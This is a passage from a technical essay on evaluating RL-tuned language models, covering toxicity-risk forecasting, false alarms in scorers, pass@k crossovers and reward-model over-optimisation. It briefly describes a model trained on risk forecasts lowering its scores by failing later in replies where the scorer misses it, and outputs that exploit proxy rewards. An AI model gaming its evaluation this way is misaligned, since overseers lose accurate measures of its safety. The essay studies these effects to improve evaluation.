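Importance sampling could estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, and entirely new requests would be a harder test.

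Later work found a setting where the straight-line forecast does much worse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic in the WildChat collection would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though it extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

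Schwarzer and Niekum note that the method assumes that the tail stays straight out to the number of prompts in deployment, and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 1,000 is of some especially provocative kind, 100,000 prompts from users will contain about 100 of them, but an evaluation set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the tamer prompts.

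This may explain why the two studies reached such different results. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each harmful substance from a single instruction, so the prompts were probably much more alike than real users' messages. A company forecasting its assistant's toxicity is in a position more like Schwarzer and Niekum's, and should treat a low forecast with suspicion.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained this way may lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by failing later in the reply, where the score doesn't register it.

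#### From a few samples per prompt to many

For larger numbers of samples per prompt, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a curve to their leakage measurements. If *L*ₖ is the leakage with *k* samples, averaged over questions, the curve is

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where a larger γ means that leakage grows faster. They fitted it to values of *k* from 1 to 128. The table compares the curve with the measurements for two of the unlearning methods from the previous section.

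| Method | Measured, *k* = 16 | Curve, *k* = 16 | Measured, *k* = 128 | Curve, *k* = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLUR-NPO | 37% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| LoUK | 29% | 36% | 60% | 52% |

The curve fits BLUR-NPO well. For LoUK, it is too high in the middle and too low at the end, and it puts the two methods in the wrong order at *k* = 128. Extrapolating to *k* = 1,000 gives 65% for BLUR-NPO and 64% for LoUK, although LoUK was already five percentage points worse at *k* = 128 and rising faster.

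The formula also assumes that leakage eventually reaches 100%. That can't be right if some prompts carry no risk, as in the earlier example where the at-least-once rate levelled off at 50%. Reisizadeh and colleagues use the curve to summarise how fast leakage grows within the measured range. It is useful for that, but a poor basis for predictions far beyond that range.

### False alarms in the maximum

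All these methods depend on the scorer that labels outputs as toxic, and every extra output is another chance for a false positive, as in the earlier example of a judge that made one mistake in 10,000. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a safe model will have an average measured toxic rate of only 1%, but 22% of prompts will have at least one output flagged as toxic in 25 samples.

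Graded scores have the same problem. If 25 outputs all have a true toxicity of 0.05, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean score will be about 0.05 but the expected maximum about 0.15. Taking the maximum selects the output whose toxicity the scorer overestimates most, just as choosing the highest-reward sample selects for the reward model's errors.

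Estimation methods estimate the probability that the scorer flags an output, so they can't measure toxicity rates below the scorer's false-alarm rate. If 1 output in 10,000 is toxic and the scorer wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless outputs, even a perfect estimate of the flagged rate will be about 100 times the true toxicity rate. To show that a scorer's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

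With importance sampling, a single mistake by the judge can cause a very large error in the estimate. In the three-reply example, a refusal has a ratio of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a harmful reply. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 draws, the estimate rises by 2 / 500 = 0.004, which is forty times the true rate. Evaluators should read the flagged outputs with the largest ratios before trusting the result.

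A second scorer can remove many false alarms with little extra work, because it only has to check the outputs that the first scorer flags. If the first scorer has a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags about 100 of 10,000 harmless outputs. If the second scorer also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the share of harmless prompts with at least one of 25 outputs wrongly flagged as toxic falls from 22% to 0.25%. If the second scorer repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, the share falls only to 7%.

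It therefore helps to choose a second scorer that works differently. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that scorers based on word overlap or semantic similarity sometimes gave high leakage scores to wrong answers, because those answers repeated most of the correct sentence without the sensitive detail. A language model judge and a scorer that checked whether the answer implied the correct one both gave them zero. Similarly, a toxicity classifier that relies on individual words could flag a polite reply that quotes a customer's insult, and a judge that processes the whole exchange might identify the error.

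The evaluator should rescore every flagged output, not only the highest-scoring one for each prompt, because the next one may be toxic even if the top one is harmless. For graded scores, a simple rule is to give each rescored output the lower of its two scores and then take the maximum again.

Checking a random sample of flagged outputs by hand gives an estimate of how many are actually toxic. Suppose the scorer flags 1% of all outputs, and a person reads 50 of these and finds 5 that are toxic. The estimated share of flagged outputs that are toxic is 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%, so the toxic rate is about 0.1% rather than 1%. The person should also read some unflagged outputs, because checking only the flagged ones can't find toxic outputs that the scorer missed.

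Evaluators can also report a high quantile of the scores alongside the maximum. With 25 outputs per prompt, the second-highest score is roughly the 95th percentile. On a harmless prompt, this score exceeds the threshold only if there are at least two false alarms, which happens for only 2.6% of such prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate per output. But a single toxic output in 25 won't push it over the threshold either. If the maximum is high and the second-highest score is low, the evaluator should read the top output to see whether it is a rare failure or a scoring mistake.

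## Finding out what the tuned model can still produce

RL tuning can make both toxic and useful outputs rare. A model that solves most problems on the first attempt may no longer produce solutions that its reference model found once in a few hundred attempts. This loss would not show up in the greedy score or the sample mean. The evaluator has to sample both models many times on each prompt and compare the results prompt by prompt to detect it.

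### Support depends on the number of samples

At each step, a language model gives every token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite output has one too. Training can make a solution a billion times less likely, but it can't reduce its probability to zero. Asking whether a model "can" produce an output is therefore only useful for a stated number of samples.

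*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of *n* sampled answers is correct, under fixed sampling settings. With 256 samples, a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being included, but one that it answers correctly 0.01% of the time has only a 2.5% chance. If tuning reduces the rate from 1% to 0.01%, the correct answer will therefore usually look lost, although about 30,000 samples would very probably include it. The definition includes the sampling settings because top-p and top-k sampling remove some tokens entirely.

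### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

If both models get the same prompts, number of samples, settings and answer checker, each prompt falls into one of four groups. The table shows Wu and colleagues' counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model with unusually long RL training. The questions covered mathematics, logic, science, coding and general facts, and each model answered each question between 1,024 and 16,384 times.

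| | Tuned model succeeds | Tuned model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference succeeds | 2,388 | 175 |
| Reference fails | 48 | 793 |

After tuning, the model no longer solved 175 questions that it had solved before, but it solved 48 new ones, so the number solved at least once fell from 2,563 to 2,436. Totals alone can hide such changes. On one set of questions from the LiveBench benchmark, another tuned model and its reference model each solved 12, but only 10 were the same.

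Some questions change groups by luck. If both models solve a question with probability 1/*n* per attempt, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them succeeds within *n* attempts. Luck alone makes losses and gains equally likely, so the evaluator can test whether the split between them is consistent with flips of a fair coin. A split of 175 to 48 is clearly too uneven. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for all eight tuned models they tested, but for three of them the difference could easily be chance. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, lost 23 questions and gained 16, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

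The results also depend on the checker. As with toxicity scorers, rare mistakes add up over thousands of attempts, and a checker that tests only the final answer will also accept lucky guesses.

### Pass@k curves and why they cross

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For yes/no rewards, it equals the expected best-of-*k* score. At *k* = 1 it is ordinary sampled accuracy, and as *k* grows it depends increasingly on the hardest problems.

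Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The reference model solves easy problems 50% of the time and hard ones 2% of the time. After tuning, the figures are 95% and 0.1%.

| *k* | Reference pass@k | Tuned pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The tuned model scores far higher with one attempt, but the reference model overtakes it at *k* = 4 because the reference still occasionally solves hard problems.

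Yue and colleagues made crossings like this famous in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. According to the summary in *The Best of N Worlds*, they tested mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and found that RL raised pass@1 while the original models did better at large *k*. They concluded that RL often narrows what a model can solve, which would mean that RL is mostly sharpening.

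Some of the gaps Wu and colleagues found are large. On a leg-counting puzzle, the first version of ProRL got 28% right with one attempt, compared with 4% for its reference. With 1,024 attempts, the reference reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On a graph-colouring task, tuning sharpened the model with no visible loss in what it could solve. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

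Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a smaller example. RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma calls the result decisive for this training set-up and cancelled a longer run because of it. However, the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 reflects a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19. The tuned model also solved none of the 10 problems that the original had failed. This is better evidence against the idea that RL enabled the model to solve new problems, but zero out of 10 would still be unsurprising if RL could unlock up to about a quarter of such problems.

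It isn't obvious why RL should make any problem harder. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(1/β) on every prompt. With β = 0.25, a success rate of 1% under the reference would rise to 36%. The ideal policy is therefore at least as likely as the reference to solve any given problem within *k* samples, for every *k*.

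Real training falls short of this ideal because the same parameters serve all the prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a policy as a choice among strategies that many prompts share. Suppose algebra works on most training problems, but a few can be solved only by trying small cases. Rewarding algebra makes the model use it more often on every problem, including those few. The paper proves that once strategies are specialised enough, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. The curves cross if the success rate falls on the hardest prompts.

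Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, describes two competition problems that a reference model solved in exactly 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, RL improved success on hard problems. The deficit at large *k* came from the 2–3% of previously solved problems on which the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer, rather than from a small loss across all problems. That answer was often the reference model's own most common mistake. For most of these problems, even starting the tuned model off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution did not help.

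### When a crossing is real

Token limits can create or hide a crossing. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, with its reference on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the curves did not cross. With 16,000 they crossed, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 32,000 the crossing was statistically clear. At the lowest limit, 31% of the reference's answers and 12% of the tuned model's were cut off, and the checker counted them as wrong.

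*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds the same problem more widely. It compares twenty published RL models with the models they came from, using eight answers per problem. Where the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the gain from RL came from finishing more answers. Given more tokens, the original models solved most of the problems on which RL had seemed to help. Finishing within the token limit helps users, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to solve new problems.

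Testing on too few problems can also mislead. Yang retested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used. Each model's curve crossed its reference's curve, but only one crossing passed Yang's statistical test, and it failed after correction for the number of models tested. Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data, with 32,000 tokens per answer.

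| Tuned model | Difference at *k* = 1 | Difference at *k* = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

There is strong statistical evidence of a crossing for the two smaller models, but neither larger model shows a clear loss. The losses at *k* = 128 are much smaller than the gains at *k* = 1, so someone who makes only a few attempts is better off with any of the tuned models.

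About 1,000 problems were enough to detect losses of two points here, but detecting a loss of about one point takes several thousand. For one loss of that size, Yang estimates that sampling 128 answers to each of 4,000 problems would detect it 88% of the time. Yang's estimate falls to 49% for the same total number of answers split across 1,000 problems, with 512 each.

### Evidence that RL can expand support

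*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, is the clearest counterexample. After 256 attempts per problem, the RL-tuned model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The tuned model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with 8 attempts at each than the starting model did with 256.

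*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) most often finds higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Wu and colleagues, using a different model, also found that RL expanded support on BoxNet.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening is largely a product of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions before RL. They trained a model with one billion parameters from scratch and applied RL to intermediate versions of it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, for example, it increased pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. When they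 fine-tuned the model first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

I doubt that this is the whole explanation. AuXSpec's starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and RL still expanded its support. But Yang applied RL directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all four runs fell behind the base model at around *k* = 200. A test that stopped at *k* = 32, as Bansal and colleagues' did, would have missed those crossings.

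Model size may also matter. Yin, Qu and colleagues (*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about gene editing. Their 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model at every *k* they tested, while the curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its starting model crossed. This agrees with Yang's results, but multiple-choice questions are a poor test at large *k*. With five options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 97% of the time, so a model can gain at large *k* just by varying its guesses more.

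*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tests whether a model can improve as much without being told which answers are correct. Some models were trained with rewards for correct answers, and others with rewards for outputs that were likely under the original model. On easier mathematics problems, methods that favour likely outputs sometimes came close to rewarding correct answers. On harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers was consistently better. Training for likely outputs was also unstable, because shorter outputs tend to be more probable. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% accuracy when trained for likely outputs but ended training at 19.6%, compared with 66.9% when trained for correct answers.

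This shows that the reward supplies information that the model's own preferences lack. But reward training may just reinforce correct answers that the original model gave only occasionally. The results are all for single attempts, so they can't show whether training also expands support.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the task is for the starting model. If that model already solves nearly every problem in 256 attempts, RL can add few solved problems but could lose many. The starting model for AuXSpec failed on 43 problems, and RL made 33 of them solvable. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, the reference model failed on 841 questions, and RL made 48 of them (6%) solvable. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a question that a model fails in thousands of attempts is usually harder than one it fails in 256. The same training can therefore look like expansion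 at *k* = 256 and sharpening at *k* = 10,000, which helps explain the disagreement.

The training data can reverse the result too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, two versions of Qwen3 moved in opposite directions on the CodeContests programming problems, one after RL on mathematics alone and the other after RL on mathematics and code. The length of training also matters. Wu and colleagues followed one model on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 training steps, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

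RL inherently struggles with problems that the model never solves, because it learns only from outputs that the model samples. Supervised fine-tuning can supply solutions from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways on the same problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, RL scored 41% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning reached 67%, the original model 63% and RL 55%. Yang likewise found that supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the original model up to *k* = 4,096.

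I think a crossing is the most likely result for small models on familiar kinds of mathematics problem, and expansion is more likely on unfamiliar tasks where the model occasionally succeeds. An evaluator can't tell from pass@1 which has happened.

### What a shrinking maximum-mean gap means

When scores are graded rather than yes/no, researchers replace pass@k with the expected maximum score over k samples, called max@k. A narrower range of outputs is one possible explanation for a smaller gap between the maximum and the mean after tuning, but there are others.

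The gap between the maximum and mean reward across K samples can shrink because the reward has a ceiling. If the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while the maximum stays at 1.00, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.05 because the typical output is now nearly as good as the best one. Sharpening has a similar effect below the ceiling, where the mean rises towards a maximum that hardly changes. The model's range has clearly shrunk only if the maximum falls.

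*The Best of N Worlds* gives mean and maximum scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CodeContests, where a program's score is the share of tests it passes. Both tuned versions were trained to raise the maximum score, one with Walder and Karkhanis's method and the other with a variant that the paper proposes.

| Model | Mean | Expected maximum of 128 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.393 |
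| Proposed variant | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.348 |
| Walder and Karkhanis's method | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.262 |

The gap between the mean and the maximum shrank with both methods. With the proposed variant, the mean rose and the maximum stayed about the same, so tuning did no visible harm. With the other method, the mean rose slightly more but the maximum fell by 0.063. On a set of simpler Python problems, the proposed variant raised the mean from 0.070 to 0.146 and the maximum from 0.619 to 0.710, so the gap widened slightly even though both scores improved. Evaluators should therefore always report the mean and the maximum alongside the gap.

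A steady maximum doesn't prove that the model has kept its range of outputs, because very different outputs can have the same score. The customer-service assistant with one stock reply would still get the maximum politeness reward. To detect a loss of range, the evaluator could list kinds of helpful reply in advance, such as offering a refund, arranging a replacement or explaining a delay, and count how many appear at least once in *K* samples.

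Measuring randomness token by token doesn't solve this problem. For ProRL, Wu and colleagues found that average next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model's answers became less varied even though its wording became more varied. Less varied answers are usually good in mathematics, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, but they could be a loss on a task with many good answers.

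### Training for the maximum

If users can check several outputs and keep the best, developers can train for max@k. Ordinary RL raises the probability of every output that scores above a baseline. Max@k training instead credits an output for how far it beats the best of *k* − 1 others, so a risky attempt that usually fails can still be worth keeping. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, call this credit the expected improvement. In a group of three outputs with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the last gets credit of 0.6 and the others get none.

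For yes/no rewards, the effect follows from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the value of a small increase in *p* is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

In ordinary training, this value is always 1. For *k* = 4, it is 2.9 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.004 when *p* is 0.9. Compared with ordinary training, training for pass@4 therefore gives more weight to problems that the model solves less than about 37% of the time, and much less to problems it already solves reliably.

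Matrenok, Menet and colleagues prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that ordinary RL reaches the same optimum if developers rescale the reward for each prompt by this factor, with *p* set to the optimal policy's success rate. They first estimate how often the reference model solves each problem, and can then train with as little as one new output per prompt. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, training with *k* above 1 usually improved pass@1 less than training with *k* = 1, but did better when the model had many attempts.

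The maximum fell under Walder and Karkhanis's method, which shows that the details still matter. Their derivation assumes fresh samples for every update, but *The Best of N Worlds* reused each batch for several updates. Takashiro and colleagues kept the objective but changed the baseline to reduce random error in training. Compared with the original method, this improved pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

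Training for the maximum reward among *k* replies is a bad idea when users see only one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for an abusive one, and the model is polite 90% of the time. With *k* = 8, at least one reply will almost always be polite, so making the model slightly more polite improves the training objective by less than a millionth as much as it would in ordinary training. The model could therefore go on abusing one user in ten. If the reward comes from an imperfect scorer, training for the maximum also favours outputs that the scorer overrates.

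### Toxic outputs

For toxicity, the aim is for the tuned model to lose support. The evaluator can use the same four groups, counting a prompt as in support if at least one of its *K* outputs is toxic. Prompts on which only the reference model gives a toxic output are apparent successes. Prompts on which only the tuned model does are possible new failures, and the evaluator should read those outputs first. A fall in average toxicity could hide these failures, much as rising accuracy hid the problems that Yang's tuned models had stopped solving.

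However, the evidence is weaker in this direction. One correct answer, if it isn't a lucky guess, proves that a model can still solve a problem, but 25 clean replies are still compatible with a toxic rate of up to 11% on that prompt. If a prompt goes from one toxic output in 25 to none, its toxic rate may not have changed. As before, testing the policy itself requires samples at temperature 1 without truncation.

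The same samples can show whether the tuned model still produces useful outputs. For each prompt, the evaluator can record whether any of the *K* replies was toxic and whether any dealt with the customer's complaint. Good tuning removes the toxic replies and keeps the useful ones, whereas tuning that makes the assistant give everyone the same stock reply removes both.

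## Testing for over-optimisation with a second score

Once the customer-service assistant has collapsed to one polite stock reply, its mean reward over 25 samples is nearly perfect, with a standard deviation of zero, and even its highest-toxicity sample is harmless. An assistant that politely solved every customer's problem could get the same three numbers. More statistics of the proxy reward wouldn't help tell the two apart, because they all describe the same set of scores, so the evaluator needs a second score for the same outputs.

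### Scoring the selected output again

For each prompt, the evaluator draws *K* outputs, picks the one with the highest proxy reward, and looks up its held-out score. Averaging these scores over prompts gives one point on a curve, and larger values of *K* give the rest. The expected proxy reward of the selected output can only rise with *K*. The held-out score also rises as long as selecting by proxy reward yields better outputs, but it falls if the selected outputs are increasingly ones whose proxy reward is too high.

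The weights for the expected maximum also give the expected held-out score of the selected output. The evaluator sorts the *n* outputs for a prompt by proxy reward, then applies the weights to their held-out scores.

Suppose staff rate five replies for usefulness. In order of proxy reward, from lowest to highest, the ratings are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3.

| *K* | Expected usefulness of the selected reply |
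| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30 |

The proxy ranks the first four replies correctly, but the reply it scores highest is poor. Selection therefore helps slightly at *K* = 2 and is harmful from *K* = 4 upwards.

A second graph shows the effect of training. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The evaluator samples from each checkpoint and plots the mean proxy reward and the mean held-out score against the number of training steps. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, training has over-optimised the proxy.

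Both graphs are necessary. The graph against *K* can reveal a faulty proxy before training starts, because it needs only samples from the starting model. But it can show no sign of a problem when a model has already collapsed. If every reply is the same, selecting the one with the highest proxy score makes no difference, so both curves are flat.

### The experiments behind the test

The test comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough ratings from people would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*K* sampling,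 and scored the results with the gold model.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gain in gold score, *R*, as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces them, with separate fitted values for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*K* and at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*K* formula after seeing results up to *K* = 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, which provides stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

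Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*K* for the same improvement, so KL is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. The methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy reward, although RL reached a higher peak gold score. In the RL runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold score. The researchers warn that this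 result may depend on the training settings, but it supports the view that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall with methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected outputs.

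### The KL divergence of best-of-K

The background section gave an upper bound of log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K* for the KL divergence between best-of-*K* sampling and the original model. It is 2.26 for *K* = 25, 5.9 for *K* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *K* = 60,000. To derive it, let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that have a lower proxy reward than a given output. For a single sample, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *K* samples, its density is *Ku*^(*K*−1), so the divergence is

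$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\log\left(Ku^{K-1}\right)du=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The calculation assumes that two samples never tie. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a version that allows for repeated outputs. If different outputs always have different scores, selection multiplies an output's probability by

$$\frac{F^K-(F^-)^K}{F-F^-}$$

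where *F* is the probability that a sample scores no higher than this output, and *F*⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose a model has only two replies, each with probability 0.5. Best-of-25 almost always returns the better one, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence is log 2, or 0.69, instead of 2.26. For a model with one stock reply, it is zero.

When samples can tie, the simple formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If each sample is given a random number to break ties, the formula is exact for the output and its number together, and dropping the number can only reduce the divergence. The difference is negligible for long, varied replies with finely graded scores, but it can be large for short answers, yes/no rewards and collapsed models.

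The formula also shows that a small *K* covers little of the curve. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a *K* of about 1,400. At *K* = 25, *d* is only 1.5 and the gold score is still rising. RL can push the proxy reward well beyond that of any of 25 samples from the starting model, so a good result at *K* = 25 doesn't show that the same proxy is safe to train on.

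### When selection helps and when it harms

Schweisthal and colleagues tested two reward models of similar size on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three language models each answered each of 1,319 problems 512 times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between taking one answer at random and having a reward model pick the best of 256 answers.

| Model answering | OASST reward model | Skywork reward model |
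| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

The OASST reward rose steadily with *K* for all three models, even though two of them became less accurate. For Qwen, the best choice was *K* = 1, which means no selection. Selecting with the same reward model improved Gemma, so a proxy that works well with one policy still needs testing on others.

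Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain a fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true quality. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises by half as much as the proxy reward, however far selection goes. They attribute most of the falls in their experiments to unusual outputs on which the proxy no longer works. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

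Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens with other kinds of error. An output can get an extreme proxy reward because it is very good or because a very large error raised its score. With normal errors, very large ones are so rare that extreme rewards still indicate high quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, an extreme reward usually comes from a large error, and the quality of the selected output eventually returns to the average. It can fall below average if the proxy makes its largest errors on bad outputs, even when those errors are normally distributed.

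Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 outputs per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the outputs in the top eighth by proxy reward were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Only one combination clearly improved and then got worse as *K* increased. With the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at *K* = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at *K* = 32. In three other combinations, including one with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, selecting by proxy reward lowered quality from the start.

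They then tested how well different statistics predicted where a limit on *K* would help, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quality of the top eighth had an AUC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.97. Both require held-out scores. The spread of the highest proxy rewards had an AUC of 0.36, which was not reliably different from chance. A limit clearly helped in only 9 of 130 tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results are still direct evidence that proxy spread is a poor warning sign.

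#### The shape of the curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, as *K* grows, any bounded held-out score either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

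This can't be true in general, because quality can fall and then recover as *K* grows. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy reward is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance that the selected output is good rises to 0.61 at *K* = 3, falls to 0.05 at *K* = 45, and recovers to 0.95 at *K* = 3,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that the curve of quality against *K* has no more turning points than the graph of true quality against proxy rank. A single peak is still a common pattern. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' own experiments with small reward models, the gold score rose and then fell. But evaluators shouldn't assume anything about values of *K* larger than those they have tested.

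More preference data delays over-optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 outputs per prompt. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

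#### Saving on held-out ratings

Held-out ratings from people are expensive, but the evaluator doesn't need to rate every output. With 25 samples per prompt and *K* = 10, the five highest-reward outputs get 94% of the weight in the estimate. The other 20 matter mainly when *K* is small.

Schweisthal and colleagues use only one rated output per prompt, chosen at random, and weight each rating by how much more often best-of-*K* would select that output. This works well for small *K*, but at *K* = 256, 3,973 ratings carried only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones. For Qwen and the OASST reward model, choosing the *K* with the highest estimated accuracy reduced accuracy in 73% of repetitions. That share fell to 14% when they used best-of-*K* selection only if a confidence bound showed an improvement.

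### Rising reward and falling spread in detoxification

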